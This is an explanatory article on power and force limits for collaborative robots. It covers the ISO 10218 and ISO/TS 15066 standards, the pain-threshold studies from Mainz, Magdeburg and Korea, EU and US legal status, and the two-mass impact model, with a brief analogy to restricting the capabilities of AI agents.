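# Power and force limits on collaborative robots, and what they suggest for restricting AI agents

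## What are collaborative robots, and what are they not allowed to do?

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot arm designed to work close to people. Ordinary industrial robots are much stronger than people, and factories usually keep them behind fences. A cobot can often work without a fence because technical standards limit how fast the arm may move, how hard it may press or strike, and where it may go. Cobots typically lift parts, handle awkward loads and tighten screws. They carry less, reach less far and move more slowly than conventional robots, according to OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA).

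The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standard for these machines. ISO (2025) defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with three or more programmable axes, used for automation in workplaces that restrict public access. The definition covers the arm, its controller and the device for teaching it new movements, but not the gripper or tool at the end of the arm. This omission matters a good deal for safety.

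### Why factories fence robots

A conventional robot arm, which may weigh more than an adult, follows a stored program that moves its tool from one position to the next. On a basic machine, that sequence doesn't change if somebody is standing in the way.

Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, recounts what happened to Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, in 1981. The plant had put a safety fence around its robot, and unhooking the fence cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it. While working on the robot's arm, he accidentally set it moving, and it crushed him. His colleagues did not know how to use the controls or that unhooking the fence would stop the robot, so they could not help him until someone managed to switch it off.

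The fence would have protected anyone who came in the intended way, but not a man who came over the top, because a fence restricts people and does not limit the robot's speed or strength. Training does not solve this problem. Posch also describes an American die-casting operator who, in 1984, crossed the safety rail around a robot to clear scrap metal from the floor, three weeks after a one-week robotics course. The back end of the robot, which he had apparently judged safe, crushed him.

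### What changes without the fence

Without a fence, people can be within reach of the arm during normal production, so something else has to protect them. Safety scanners and light curtains can stop the robot when someone approaches. Nelson Shea (2025) points out in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the robot's own monitored limits can also provide protection. She chaired the ISO group that revised the standard and works for the cobot maker Universal Robots.

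A better controller, one that notices people and chooses sensible movements around them, would not give the same protection. If it steers clear of the worker 9,999 times in 10,000, the worker's injury on the remaining occasion depends on how hard the arm is able to hit. A capability restriction covers that case. It is a bound on what a system is able to do, and it holds whatever instructions the system receives and whatever its controller selects. A speed cap on a robot is a capability restriction if a separate monitor stops the arm whenever it exceeds the cap, even when the task program has a bug or an operator has typed in the wrong number. A line in the task program that sets a low speed is not a capability restriction, because the next edit can remove it.

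Developers of AI agents, which are AI models that act through software tools, face a similar choice. They can train the model to act well, limit what its tools can do, or do both.

A restriction protects people only from hazards that depend on the quantity it limits. A force limit doesn't prevent burns from a hot workpiece, and a speed limit does little to protect a finger under a blade. The robot standards therefore contain several methods, each limiting a different quantity, and the people who build a robot cell have to choose among them.

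### Four ways to share a space

A worker might set gearbox housings into a fixture at a bench where a robot arm drives the screws into each cover. OSHwiki describes four methods that would let the two share this space.

Under **monitored standstill**, formerly called "safety-rated monitored stop", the arm halts when the worker steps into its workspace to seat a new housing, and it resumes when the worker leaves. The motors may keep their power, but the control system continuously checks that the arm stays still. The arm's speed limit is zero while anyone is inside. The worker and the arm never move in the workspace at the same time, so the method is simple, but it is slow if the worker has to step in often.

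**Hand-guided control** suits a heavier version of the job. The arm holds a cover that is awkward to lift, and the worker steers it into place with a handle or joystick that has an emergency stop. During this phase, the arm moves only when the worker guides it and stops as soon as the worker lets go. Limits on speed and position prevent even a clumsy push from throwing the cover across the bench.

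With **speed and separation monitoring**, the arm and the worker can both move freely as long as they stay apart. A laser scanner, depth camera or radar tracks the worker, and the arm slows or stops as the gap closes. The required gap depends on how fast each of them is moving, how quickly the controller and brakes respond, and how accurately the sensor measures. Suppose the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second and the system takes half a second to stop the arm. The worker covers 0.8 metres in that time. If the arm travels another 0.3 metres towards the worker before it stops, and the scanner may be wrong by 0.1 metres, the stop has to begin when the two are 1.2 metres apart. A slower arm stops sooner, so it can work closer to the worker. The method therefore limits the arm's speed according to its distance from the worker, and it rules out work in which both handle the same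 part while the arm is moving.

**Power and force limiting** is the method most people have in mind when they talk about cobots. It allows the arm to touch the worker, who may reach in to straighten a cover while the arm is coming down, but it caps the force and pressure of the contact. Sensors in or on the robot detect the contact and trigger a stop, sometimes followed by a short reversal to free the person. Because the robot usually stops only after contact, the arm has to be safe for people to touch. OSHwiki takes this to mean soft surfaces, cushioning and no sharp edges.

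Force and pressure need separate caps because the same push can be harmless or painful depending on the area of contact. A force of 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag, produces a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre when spread over ten square centimetres of padding, and 100 when applied through a screwdriver tip of half a square centimetre. Matthias Umbreit, who sits on ISO's robotics committee, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that the pressure limit matters most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, while the force limit usually governs broad contact with the robot arm.

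The limits also depend on whether the body part can move away. If the arm traps a finger against the gearbox, this is clamping contact, which the standards call quasi-static. If the arm's elbow bumps a shoulder that can recoil, this is impact contact, which is brief and which the standards call transient. The limits for both kinds derive largely from measurements of when pressure starts to hurt.

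With any of the four methods, a builder can also limit the arm's workspace with mechanical stops, electromechanical switches or software boundaries, so that it never reaches the aisle behind the bench. When the control system detects a fault in one of its safety functions, the arm must stop. According to OSHwiki, it may resume autonomous work only after an operator deliberately restarts it from outside the shared space.

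### How the rules developed

The standard behind these methods is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot and is mainly for manufacturers. Part 2 covers the finished installation and is mainly for integrators, the companies that build a robot into a working cell and must show that the cell is safe. The 2011 version of the standard did not distinguish between a small arm beside an assembly bench and a large one lifting car bodies. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), who work at Inail, Italy's workplace accident insurance institute, complain in *New standards for industrial robots* that this version left manufacturers and integrators with a heavy risk assessment (the documented search for hazards and the choice of measures against them), often without indicating which measures to adopt.

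ISO/TS 15066 filled part of the gap in 2016 by setting out the first standardised safety requirements for people and robots working together. It was a technical specification, which has less standing than a full ISO standard. For nearly a decade afterwards, builders had to read two documents side by side.

The revision took almost eight years. Nelson Shea says the expert group had 160 members, most of them from industry, including robot makers, integrators and end users. ISO published the new edition, which includes most of the technical specification, in February 2025. The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, which are monitored limits or stops that run separately from the task program. The new one requires more than 20, by Nelson Shea's count, and adds cybersecurity requirements. She expects the 2011 edition to lapse in spring 2027 and ISO/TS 15066 to eventually become a separate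 standard.

The 2025 edition of Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, also cut the list of capabilities for collaborative applications to three: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Monitored standstill is still a safety function, but Ferraro and colleagues note that it no longer counts as a collaborative capability. OSHwiki still lists it with the other three.

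The earlier edition of ISO 10218 became ANSI R15.06 in the United States and CSA Z434 in Canada. *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (The Robot Report, 2025) described work on new versions of both. The new American edition is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, named for the American National Standards Institute and the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry group. *Q&A* (Mattalian, 2026), an interview with an A3 leader in Automation World, covers the new edition among other topics.

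These rules apply to few settings outside factories. ISO 10218 covers working adults in places where the public does not normally go, including laboratories and warehouses. It excludes homes, hospitals, military use and service robots that the public can approach. It also does not cover the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform.

### Why the application is collaborative and the robot is not

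The 2025 text does not use the term "collaborative robot" because, according to ISO, collaboration "relates to the application and not to the robot alone". The application is the robot together with its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding equipment. It is collaborative if the robot and operator are in the same safeguarded space for at least part of the sequence.

The gearbox bench shows why the change matters. If the arm has a padded gripper, a worker may bump into it all day without harm. If the gripper is replaced with a deburring blade, the same arm, with the same force limit and certificate, can cut someone. ISO makes a similar point about payloads, contrasting a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. The word "collaborative" in a sales brochure would not protect a buyer from the blade or the bolt, because the arm's manufacturer cannot know what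 a customer will attach to it.

The industry still uses the word "cobot." Its global association, the International Federation of Robotics, defines cobots by their power- and force-limiting functions and their purpose of working alongside people, according to OSHwiki. The word is still useful for an arm designed for collaborative applications, but the safety case has to cover the whole application, and an integrator has to redo it when the tool or the task changes in a way that affects the hazards.

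### Two classes of robot

The 2025 edition also sorts robots by how much harm they could do. According to Ferraro and colleagues, a Class I robot has moving parts that weigh 10 kilograms or less, cannot move its tool faster than 250 millimetres per second, and cannot press with more than 50 newtons. These limits apply to the most the arm can physically do, ignoring every safety function, so a manufacturer cannot bring a strong arm into Class I by setting a low limit in software.

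Ferraro and colleagues compared these figures with the pain measurements behind the contact limits, which came from the University of Mainz in Germany. Both the 50-newton force and the resulting pressure, 100 newtons per square centimetre on the test method's half-square-centimetre area, are below the pain-onset values for every part of the body that the Mainz researchers studied. A table in the text that Ferraro and colleagues examined gives a minimum contact area of one square centimetre, which would halve the calculated pressure for the same force, and they ask for clarification.

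A weak arm faces looser safety requirements. Its safety functions need only reach performance level b, on a reliability scale from a to e, while most of those on a stronger robot need level d. This is reasonable, since a failed limit does less damage when the arm is weak. But the looser requirements apply only to the robot itself. Ferraro and colleagues warn that an integrator who uses a Class I arm for a riskier job, such as one with a dangerous tool, may need level c or higher for the whole installation and will have to add or upgrade safety functions to reach it.

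All other robots are Class II, and Umbreit expects that to include the vast majority of industrial robots. A cobot that can swing its tool at a metre per second belongs in Class II however gentle its settings, because it can exceed its limits and relies on a safety function to stay within them. A Class I robot lacks the strength and speed to exceed its limits. Both are capability restrictions, but a wrong setting or a failed sensor can remove only the Class II restriction.

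### What legal force the limits have

ISO standards are voluntary on their own. Any legal force they have comes from the law around them, which differs between the United States and the European Union.

The United States has no federal rule specifically for industrial robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, relies on its general rules for guarding machines and on every employer's statutory duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards. R15.06 matters mostly because an inspector can cite it as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard and knew how to reduce it.

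EU law is more structured. It sets mandatory essential health and safety requirements for machinery. The technical detail comes mainly from harmonised standards, as EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* explains. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take the product to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer may instead show directly that the product meets those requirements. OSHwiki therefore overstates the position when it says that robots for collaborative use "must comply" with EN ISO 10218, the European version of ISO 10218. The testing company Intertek (2026) more accurately describes the standards as voluntary but the most defensible basis for showing that a product complies.

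The presumption starts only when the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which took 19 months for the 2025 robot standards. Umbreit says it was uncertain whether this would happen at all because of an unresolved copyright question arising from the European Court of Justice's Malamud ruling. The references appeared on 7 September 2026, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026).

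That listing will give the robot standards a presumption of conformity for about four and a half months. It falls under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces on 20 January 2027, and the September decision repeals the whole list of standards from the same day. After that, a manufacturer will need a listing under the new Regulation to get the same presumption. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one for ISO 10218, though according to Intertek it asked the European standards bodies in January 2025 to revise the existing harmonised standards. The start date looks firm, and the Swedish research institute RISE's *Webinar* for manufacturers, from autumn 2026, also gives it as 20 January.

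The Regulation's definitions fit the shift from robot to application well. An arm on its own is "partly completed machinery", because it cannot perform a specific application until someone builds it into a larger machine. A company that assembles a cell for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a factory that buys an arm and bolts on its own gripper takes on a manufacturer's duties. A software edit can also count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, so that the machine needs new guards or protective devices and a change to its safety control system.

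## Where do the force and pressure limits come from?

The force and pressure limits come from a table in ISO/TS 15066. A builder who chooses power and force limiting has to keep contact between robot and worker below them. The table covers 29 points on the body, from the middle of the forehead to the calf. For clamping contact, it sets a maximum pressure at each point and a maximum force for the region around it. The limits for impact contact are multiples of those figures. ISO carried the limits over unchanged into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*).

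Researchers at the University of Mainz measured the clamping pressure limits on volunteers. The clamping force limits come from older German recommendations, which were based mainly on published literature. The impact limits are generally twice the clamping limits. Only the clamping pressure limits therefore come from a large study designed to measure pain, and other laboratories have since questioned those as well.

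### Measuring pain in Mainz

German accident insurers, whose umbrella organisation is DGUV, paid for much of the research behind the table. According to *Pain threshold map*, from DGUV's research institute IFA, the older guideline limits came from literature studies and scattered laboratory tests. DGUV financed the Mainz study, completed in October 2014, to replace them with measured pain-onset thresholds. The pain-onset threshold is the force or pressure at which a person reports that a feeling of pressure has turned into slight pain.

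The researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. They held each volunteer still in a test rig and pressed on one body point at a time with an algometer, which pushes a plunger into the body and records the force. The plunger had a square face, 14 by 14 millimetres, with rounded edges. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons a second until the volunteer pressed a button on first feeling pain. The researchers measured each of the 29 points three times and obtained about 9,000 usable readings.

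A flat plunger does not press evenly on a body, so a pressure-sensitive film on the plunger recorded how the load was spread. *Pressure pain thresholds*, by Geissler, Letzel and colleagues, reports uneven patterns with sharp peaks over bone and higher pressure around the plunger's corners over muscle. The Mainz pressure thresholds are the peak pressures, not the average over the plunger's face.

Pain thresholds varied widely. In DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, half the volunteers reported pain in the chewing muscle at the side of the jaw by a peak pressure of 66 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²), but a tenth reported it by 34 and a tenth had still not reported it at 182. On the pad of the index finger, the corresponding figures were 185, 84 and 341. Most of the variation came from differences between people. Men and metal workers had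 higher thresholds, and age made little difference.

The procedure left ten volunteers with small bruises on the pelvis, thigh or calf, though the researchers counted only 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements. DGUV concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping healthy people, but warned against simply applying the results to sick people.

### Forces from the literature, and impacts by doubling

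The force limits are older than the pressure limits. According to IFA's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, its researchers searched the literature and databases for injuries caused by external mechanical loads, then used what they found to set initial reference limits for each area of a simple body model. The insurers published these limits in a 2009 recommendation on collaborative workplaces and revised it in 2011. ISO/TS 15066 later built on that recommendation.

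In *From Head to Toe* (2019), Roland Behrens and Norbert Elkmann of Fraunhofer IFF, an applied research institute in Magdeburg, describe a review that searched more than 800 sources for volunteer studies that had ethical approval and caused nothing worse than a bruise. Few of these studies dealt with impacts, and it was often unclear what degree of harm a figure referred to. They concluded that nobody could derive impact thresholds from the existing literature.

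The clamping forces are vague in the same way. Zanella and colleagues say the older recommendations give forces associated with a low risk of minor injury, which is a more permissive limit than the first slight pain. The pressure and force columns of the table may therefore correspond to different degrees of harm, although builders read them side by side.

The table sets higher limits for impacts because the body tolerates brief loads better than sustained ones. A contact that lasts under half a second may reach twice the clamping force and twice the clamping pressure. IFA describes the factors it applied as estimates. The skull and face have no impact allowance, and Behrens and Elkmann write that impacts to the head and neck region "are currently not allowed".

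### The Magdeburg study

Fraunhofer IFF and doctors from Magdeburg's university ran three linked studies between 2015 and 2019 to replace the unverified figures, again with insurers' money. Behrens and Pliske (2019) report the results in *Human-Robot Collaboration*. The team recruited 112 working-age volunteers, 68 men and 44 women, and tested 28 of the 29 body points.

For clamping, the team used an algometer supplied by IFA, the same system that Mainz had used, and drove it with a hand crank. The volunteer held a three-position switch. The middle position let the crank push the rod forward. At the first slight pain, the volunteer pushed the switch to its last position and the rod sprang back. One probe was a copy of the Mainz square, to represent a semi-sharp edge. The other was a foam disc 30 millimetres across, which spread the load evenly, to represent a blunt surface such as a padded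 robot arm.

For impacts, the team built a pendulum that swung a weight of about 6 or 16 kilograms into the volunteer at up to 1.25 metres per second. Those weights are in the range of a cobot's effective mass, the share of the robot's mass that takes part in a collision. The volunteer could not stop an impact halfway, so the experimenter made each blow slightly faster than the last until the volunteer said "stop". The pain threshold lay between the last painless blow and the first painful one, so the team used the midpoint. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so they would not tense their muscles before the blow.

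The three studies produced about 29,000 individual results. At every tested point, it took more force to cause pain with brief contact than with slow contact, and with the foam disc than with the small square. No volunteer was injured. Men had higher thresholds than women on most of the trunk, arms and legs, but the team found no reliable difference on the fingers or most of the head. Unlike the Mainz study, the Magdeburg studies found no significant difference between industrial workers and others.

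The measurements also tested whether the impact limit should be twice the clamping limit. For force, the ratio of impact limit to clamping limit ranged from 1.1 at the temple and 1.2 at the breastbone to 2.8 at the end joint of the index finger. For pressure, it ranged from 1.2 to 4.7. A single factor of two is therefore too high for the head and much of the trunk, and lower than necessary for the fingers and palm. The table below compares the impact limits obtained by doubling the standard's clamping limits with those that Behrens and Pliske propose.

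| Body point | Impact force, standard (N) | Impact force, Behrens and Pliske (N) | Impact pressure, standard (N/cm²) | Impact pressure, Behrens and Pliske (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder joint | 420 | 110 | 320 | 110 |
| Breastbone | 280 | 110 | 240 | 90 |
| Abdominal muscle | 220 | 80 | 280 | 50 |
| Upper-arm muscle | 300 | 130 | 380 | 110 |
| Index finger pad, weaker hand | 280 | 410 | 540 | 250 |
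| Back of the weaker hand | 280 | 250 | 380 | 470 |
| Thigh muscle | 440 | 220 | 500 | 160 |

The standard's impact limits for the trunk are two to six times as high as the Magdeburg proposals. For the hand, the part most likely to be near a gripper, the two sets are much closer, and the Magdeburg limits are higher in some cases.

The Magdeburg figures also have weaknesses. The clamping pressures come from a control group of only 11 people, because the team ran that test mainly to check the Mainz results. The impact figures for the head, breastbone and abdomen come from 20 people. The team also strapped the body part in place for the impacts. A worker's arm or shoulder can usually swing away, so the thresholds may be lower than they would be in a real collision.

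### Who feels pain at the limit

For each point, the limit is the 75th percentile of the measured thresholds. A person's threshold is the force at which they first feel pain. If a robot pressed 100 people with a force equal to the limit, about 75 of them would feel pain, because their thresholds are at or below that force.

The Magdeburg team later fitted a curve to the thresholds at each body point, which makes it possible to work through a case. For a blunt clamp on the breastbone, the fitted parameters give this formula:

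force in newtons = exp(3.61 + 0.64 × m + 0.30 × ln(q / (1 − q)))

Here m is the share of men in the group, and q is the fraction of people who have reported pain by the time the force reaches the given value. The team assumed a workforce that is 70% male, so m is 0.7. For the 75th percentile, q is 0.75, the logarithm of 0.75/0.25 is about 1.10, and the exponent is 4.39, which gives a force of about 80 newtons. The team got 79 newtons using unrounded parameters. For the 25th percentile, the logarithm is about −1.10, and the force is about 42 newtons.

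So at 79 newtons, roughly three quarters of such a group would report slight pain. For three quarters of them to report no pain, the limit would have to be about 42 newtons, just over half that.

Women also feel pain at much lower forces than men, which the average does not show. According to the fitted curve, half of the women feel pain by about 37 newtons and half of the men by about 70. At 79 newtons, about 93% of women and 60% of men would have reported pain. In a group of 70 men and 30 women, that is about 70 people. The formula gives a slightly higher figure, 75, because it treats everyone in a mixed group as partway between a man and a woman.

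The standard's force limits did not come from these measurements, and its limit for the breastbone is 140 newtons. According to the Magdeburg curve, more than nine in ten people would feel pain at that force. The highest of the team's 200 readings on the breastbone with the foam disc was 158 newtons.

The limits are meant to prevent injury, but a contact at the limit will still cause most people slight pain, so it is wrong to describe contact within the limits as painless. IFA's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) likewise classes such contacts as unpleasant events, not injuries. The three-quarters figure applies only when a robot presses as hard as the limit permits, and fewer people would feel pain in a cell that stays well below it.

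### The Korean trials and the disagreement over pressure

A group at Kyung Hee University in South Korea has run three trials. In the first, *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019), researchers pressed a plunger the same size as the one used in Mainz against 15 body points on 90 men aged 20 to 50. Average pain thresholds ranged from 65 N/cm² at the nerve on the inside of the elbow to 196 N/cm² on the back of the hand. Men under 30 had lower thresholds than older men at all 15 points, by up to about a third.

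In the second trial, Han, Park and colleagues (*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, 2022) tested all 29 points on 40 men in their twenties. During each push, they recorded one value when the pressure became painful and another when the volunteer could bear no more. The next table compares the standard's clamping limits with the 75th percentiles for pain onset from Magdeburg and from this trial.

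| Body point | Pressure, standard (N/cm²) | Pressure, Behrens and Pliske | Pressure, Han and colleagues | Force, standard (N) | Force, Behrens and Pliske | Force, Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 61 | 130 | 100 | 111 |
| Breastbone | 120 | 70 | 39 | 140 | 90 | 50 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 40 | 39 | 110 | 60 | 37 |
| Upper-arm muscle | 190 | 90 | 61 | 150 | 100 | 59 |
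| Index finger pad, weaker hand | 270 | 80 | 135 | 140 | 160 | 157 |
| Back of the weaker hand | 190 | 180 | 148 | 140 | 140 | 96 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 80 | 71 | 220 | 160 | 87 |

On the trunk, upper arm and thigh, both laboratories measured pain at levels well below the standard's limits. At the pelvic bone, where the standard allows 180 newtons, three quarters of the Korean volunteers had reached the most pain they could bear by 178 newtons.

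The results differ most for peak pressure on soft tissue. Mainz measured a 90th percentile of 335 N/cm² on the abdomen, while Magdeburg measured 49 N/cm² in a control group with the same share of men. The two laboratories used the same design of plunger, and the forces they measured were much closer. This suggests that volunteers in both places felt pain at comparable loads, and that the laboratories converted the film's readings into pressures differently.

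The Magdeburg team argued that the Mainz value is physically implausible. Mainz reported a force of only 36 newtons for the same point, which is about 18 N/cm² when spread evenly over the plunger's face of just under two square centimetres. The peak pressure would therefore have to be about 18 times the average, even though the tissue is soft enough to even out the load. Geissler and colleagues observed corner effects that could explain part of the difference, and they advise caution with peak pressures at the abdomen, breastbone, forehead and spine.

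Magdeburg's pressures are also open to doubt. Its film did not cover the whole face of the probe, so the team estimated the missing values, and it ran out of budget for the computer simulation that would have checked the method. The first Korean trial provides a third measurement, with a 90th-percentile pressure for men on the abdomen of 122 N/cm², compared with 71 N/cm² for men in the Magdeburg control group. That is much closer to Magdeburg's value than to Mainz's.

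The impact tests give another reason to doubt the Mainz pressures. People usually tolerate brief loads better than sustained ones, but if the Mainz pressures were right, a brief blow would hurt at a lower pressure than a slow squeeze at 18 of the 28 points Magdeburg tested. With Magdeburg's own clamping pressures, a blow needs more pressure than a squeeze to hurt at every point. Magdeburg's impact and clamping readings came from the same laboratory and the same kind of film, so this shows that its results are consistent with one another but doesn't prove they are correct.

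A labelling problem makes the comparison harder. The Magdeburg team noticed that the pressures the Mainz researchers published as 80th percentiles in 2019 were identical to those they had earlier reported as 90th percentiles. The DGUV summary supports the earlier label, as it gives 182 N/cm² as the 90th percentile at the chewing muscle. Anyone who trusts the 2019 label will overestimate how much pressure people tolerate. The error does not seem to have reached the standard. Its limit at the chewing muscle is 110 N/cm², which lies between the Mainz median of 66 and the 90th percentile of 182, as a 75th percentile should.

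The studies also defined pain differently. Park and colleagues told volunteers to stop at 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, which they compared to half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. Han and colleagues used a milder definition, pain that would still leave the person willing to use the robot. On the forehead, the 75th percentile of the pressure threshold was 124 N/cm² in Park's trial and 61 N/cm² in Han's. The volunteers' ages and the equipment differed too, but a threshold based on volunteers' judgement will depend on how the experimenter defines pain.

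Behrens and Pliske wrote in 2019 that they did not believe the Mainz limits represent people's pain thresholds, and they strongly recommended their own table for future standards. The 2025 edition kept the old table. IFA has said that researchers submitted the newer results to the standards committees, and that the committees will take them into account in the next revision. Until then, the pressure limits for soft tissue are the least trustworthy part of the table, and a builder who expects contact with a worker's abdomen or thigh has good reason to stay well below them.

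### Why the line is pain and not injury

Pain is harder to measure objectively than a bruise because it depends on mood, expectation and the wording of instructions. Park and colleagues give two reasons for basing the limits on it anyway. First, there are no accurate data on the thresholds for mild injury, partly because it is hard to justify injuring volunteers to get them. Second, pain begins at lower loads than injury does, so a limit set at the onset of pain should also prevent injury.

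Little data is available for basing limits on injury instead of pain. The pilot study that Behrens and Elkmann describe used groups of 14, 4 and 3 people and tested only the upper arm, forearm and back of the hand. The experimenters waited more than a week between blows, compared with a few seconds in the pain study. Looking at the skin missed some injuries, and magnetic resonance imaging was more reliable.

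From this and other small studies, the Magdeburg team estimates that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the load at which pain begins. A slide in the 2019 presentation puts pain thresholds above injury thresholds, but this is probably a slip, given the team's later estimate.

Force alone is also a poor guide to harm. In one of the pilot's collisions, a 16.5-kilogram weight struck a volunteer at 1 metre per second with a peak force of 928 newtons and a peak pressure of 80 N/cm², and the volunteer rated the pain at 3. In another, at almost the same speed and weight, the peak force was only 292 newtons, but the peak pressure was 366 N/cm² and the pain rating was 4. An injury limit would need reliable data for different shapes of contact as well as for each part of the body, and those data do not exist for the trunk or the head.

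Han and colleagues would raise the limits to the most pain a person can bear, because limits based on the first slight pain make robots slower and less productive. In their trial, a few volunteers had reddened skin or bruises after reaching that level of pain, but none needed hospital treatment. Two of the researchers work for Safetics, a Korean robot-safety company, though this does not invalidate the measurements.

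A bigger problem is that the volunteers were healthy men in their twenties who had agreed to be hurt and could stop the test. The trial provides no evidence about a woman of 60 who hasn't agreed to be hurt and gets hit by a robot arm several times in a shift. The gap between pain and injury leaves a margin for people like her, as well as for errors in the measurements. This is a good reason to keep pain as the limit until somebody has measured injury thresholds on a broad range of people.

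However, the standard's limits do not leave that gap everywhere. At the shoulder joint, the Magdeburg team found that a blunt impact began to hurt at about 110 newtons. If bruising begins at three times that force, or about 330 newtons, the standard's impact limit of 420 newtons is high enough to cause it. This estimate is rough because nobody has measured bruising at that point and the factor of three comes from small samples.

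The strapping may also have lowered the Magdeburg threshold. In the third Korean trial, described in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), researchers swung a pendulum at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men who were not strapped down. Their pain thresholds were higher than Magdeburg's, although the larger contact surfaces may have contributed. They were still lower than the standard's impact limits.

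### The head and neck

The evidence is weakest for the parts of the body where a mistake would do the most harm. The Magdeburg doctors ruled out any test on the neck muscle, because nerves that control vital functions run close to it and a blow could make a volunteer lose consciousness and fall. Behrens and Pliske therefore estimated the neck limits by multiplying the chewing-muscle limits by 1.1, since the forces measured in the Mainz study were similar at the two points. The team's later analysis instead multiplied the temple limits by 1.2. The Mainz study and the second Korean trial did include pressing on the neck, but only slowly, so none of these studies measured an impact there.

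The team tested the head last, after tests on the limbs had shown that pain came well before injury, and raised the pendulum's speed in steps of 0.01 metres per second instead of the usual 0.05. At the forehead, temple and chewing muscle, an impact took only 10% to 40% more force to cause pain than a slow clamp did, which supports the decision not to apply the factor of two there. Park and colleagues left out every point on the face except the forehead, to avoid damaging thin skin. The eyes, nose, teeth and throat are not among the 29 points.

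A builder therefore cannot use the table to show that a blow to the face is acceptable, however gently the robot moves. At the gearbox bench, a worker who bends down to look under a cover may put their head in the arm's path. The builder has to prevent that contact, for example by keeping the arm below head height or using a scanner to stop the arm before the worker leans in.

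## How does a force limit become a speed limit?

A force limit describes what happens during contact, but a builder has to choose the robot's speed before contact happens. Braking after contact does little to soften the first blow, because its force peaks within about a hundredth of a second. Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, fitted a touch-sensitive skin to a UR10e, a cobot made by Universal Robots. The arm took a median of 0.22 seconds to stop after the skin detected contact. The force of the first blow therefore depends mostly on the arm's speed at contact.

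ISO/TS 15066 contains a short physical model that converts a force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues point out that the model, like the limits, passed unchanged into the 2025 edition.

### Two masses and a spring

The model represents the robot and the body part as two blocks on a line with a spring between them. The robot's block has the robot's effective mass, m_R, and the body part's block has mass m_H. The spring represents skin and flesh, and its stiffness k is the force needed to compress it by one metre. The robot approaches at speed v, and the body part is at rest.

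When the blocks meet, the spring slows the robot and pushes the body part away. The spring goes on compressing for as long as the robot is the faster of the two. The force is therefore greatest at the moment when both move at the same speed, w. Momentum, which is mass times speed, is the same before the collision and at that moment:

m_R v = (m_R + m_H) w, so w = m_R v / (m_R + m_H)

The energy of motion is half the mass times the square of the speed. Before contact it is ½ m_R v². At greatest compression it is ½ (m_R + m_H) w², which equals ½ m_R² v² / (m_R + m_H). The missing energy is in the spring:

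½ m_R v² − ½ m_R² v² / (m_R + m_H) = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is the reduced mass of the pair, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F stores energy F² / (2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force at a given speed and, turned round, the highest speed for a given force limit:

F = v √(μk), so v = F / √(μk)

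Doubling the force limit doubles the permitted speed, while quadrupling the stiffness of the body part halves it. The formula divides by the square root of stiffness, so a small percentage error in stiffness changes the speed less than the same percentage error in the force limit. Zanella and colleagues describe the speed as inversely dependent on stiffness, which leaves out the square root.

In *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) call the speed limit over-cautious, partly because the specification derives it from a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies stay together afterwards. Real bodies bounce apart to some degree. Zanella and colleagues reply that the bounce comes too late to matter. The derivation above supports this, since no step uses anything that happens after the moment of greatest compression.

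The model leaves out two things that matter in a factory. It treats the robot as a coasting block, but a real robot's motors may keep pushing, so the formula covers the peak of the impact and not the squeeze that can follow. It also assumes the worker is standing still. If a hand moves towards the robot at half a metre per second, the builder has to subtract that speed from the robot's permitted speed.

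### The hand, worked through

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's body model, which gives the hands and fingers a clamping force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 0.6 kilograms. Suppose the robot has an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms, roughly what the specification's rule gives for the Franka Emika arm, a light cobot common in research laboratories.

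If the hand is free to recoil, the impact limit of 280 newtons applies. The reduced mass is 5.5 × 0.6 / 6.1, or 0.54 kilograms, and the stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre. The square root of their product is about 201, and dividing 280 by 201 gives a speed limit of 1.39 metres per second. At that speed, the model's spring compresses by 3.7 millimetres, and the hand and robot are moving together at 1.25 metres per second about four milliseconds after contact.

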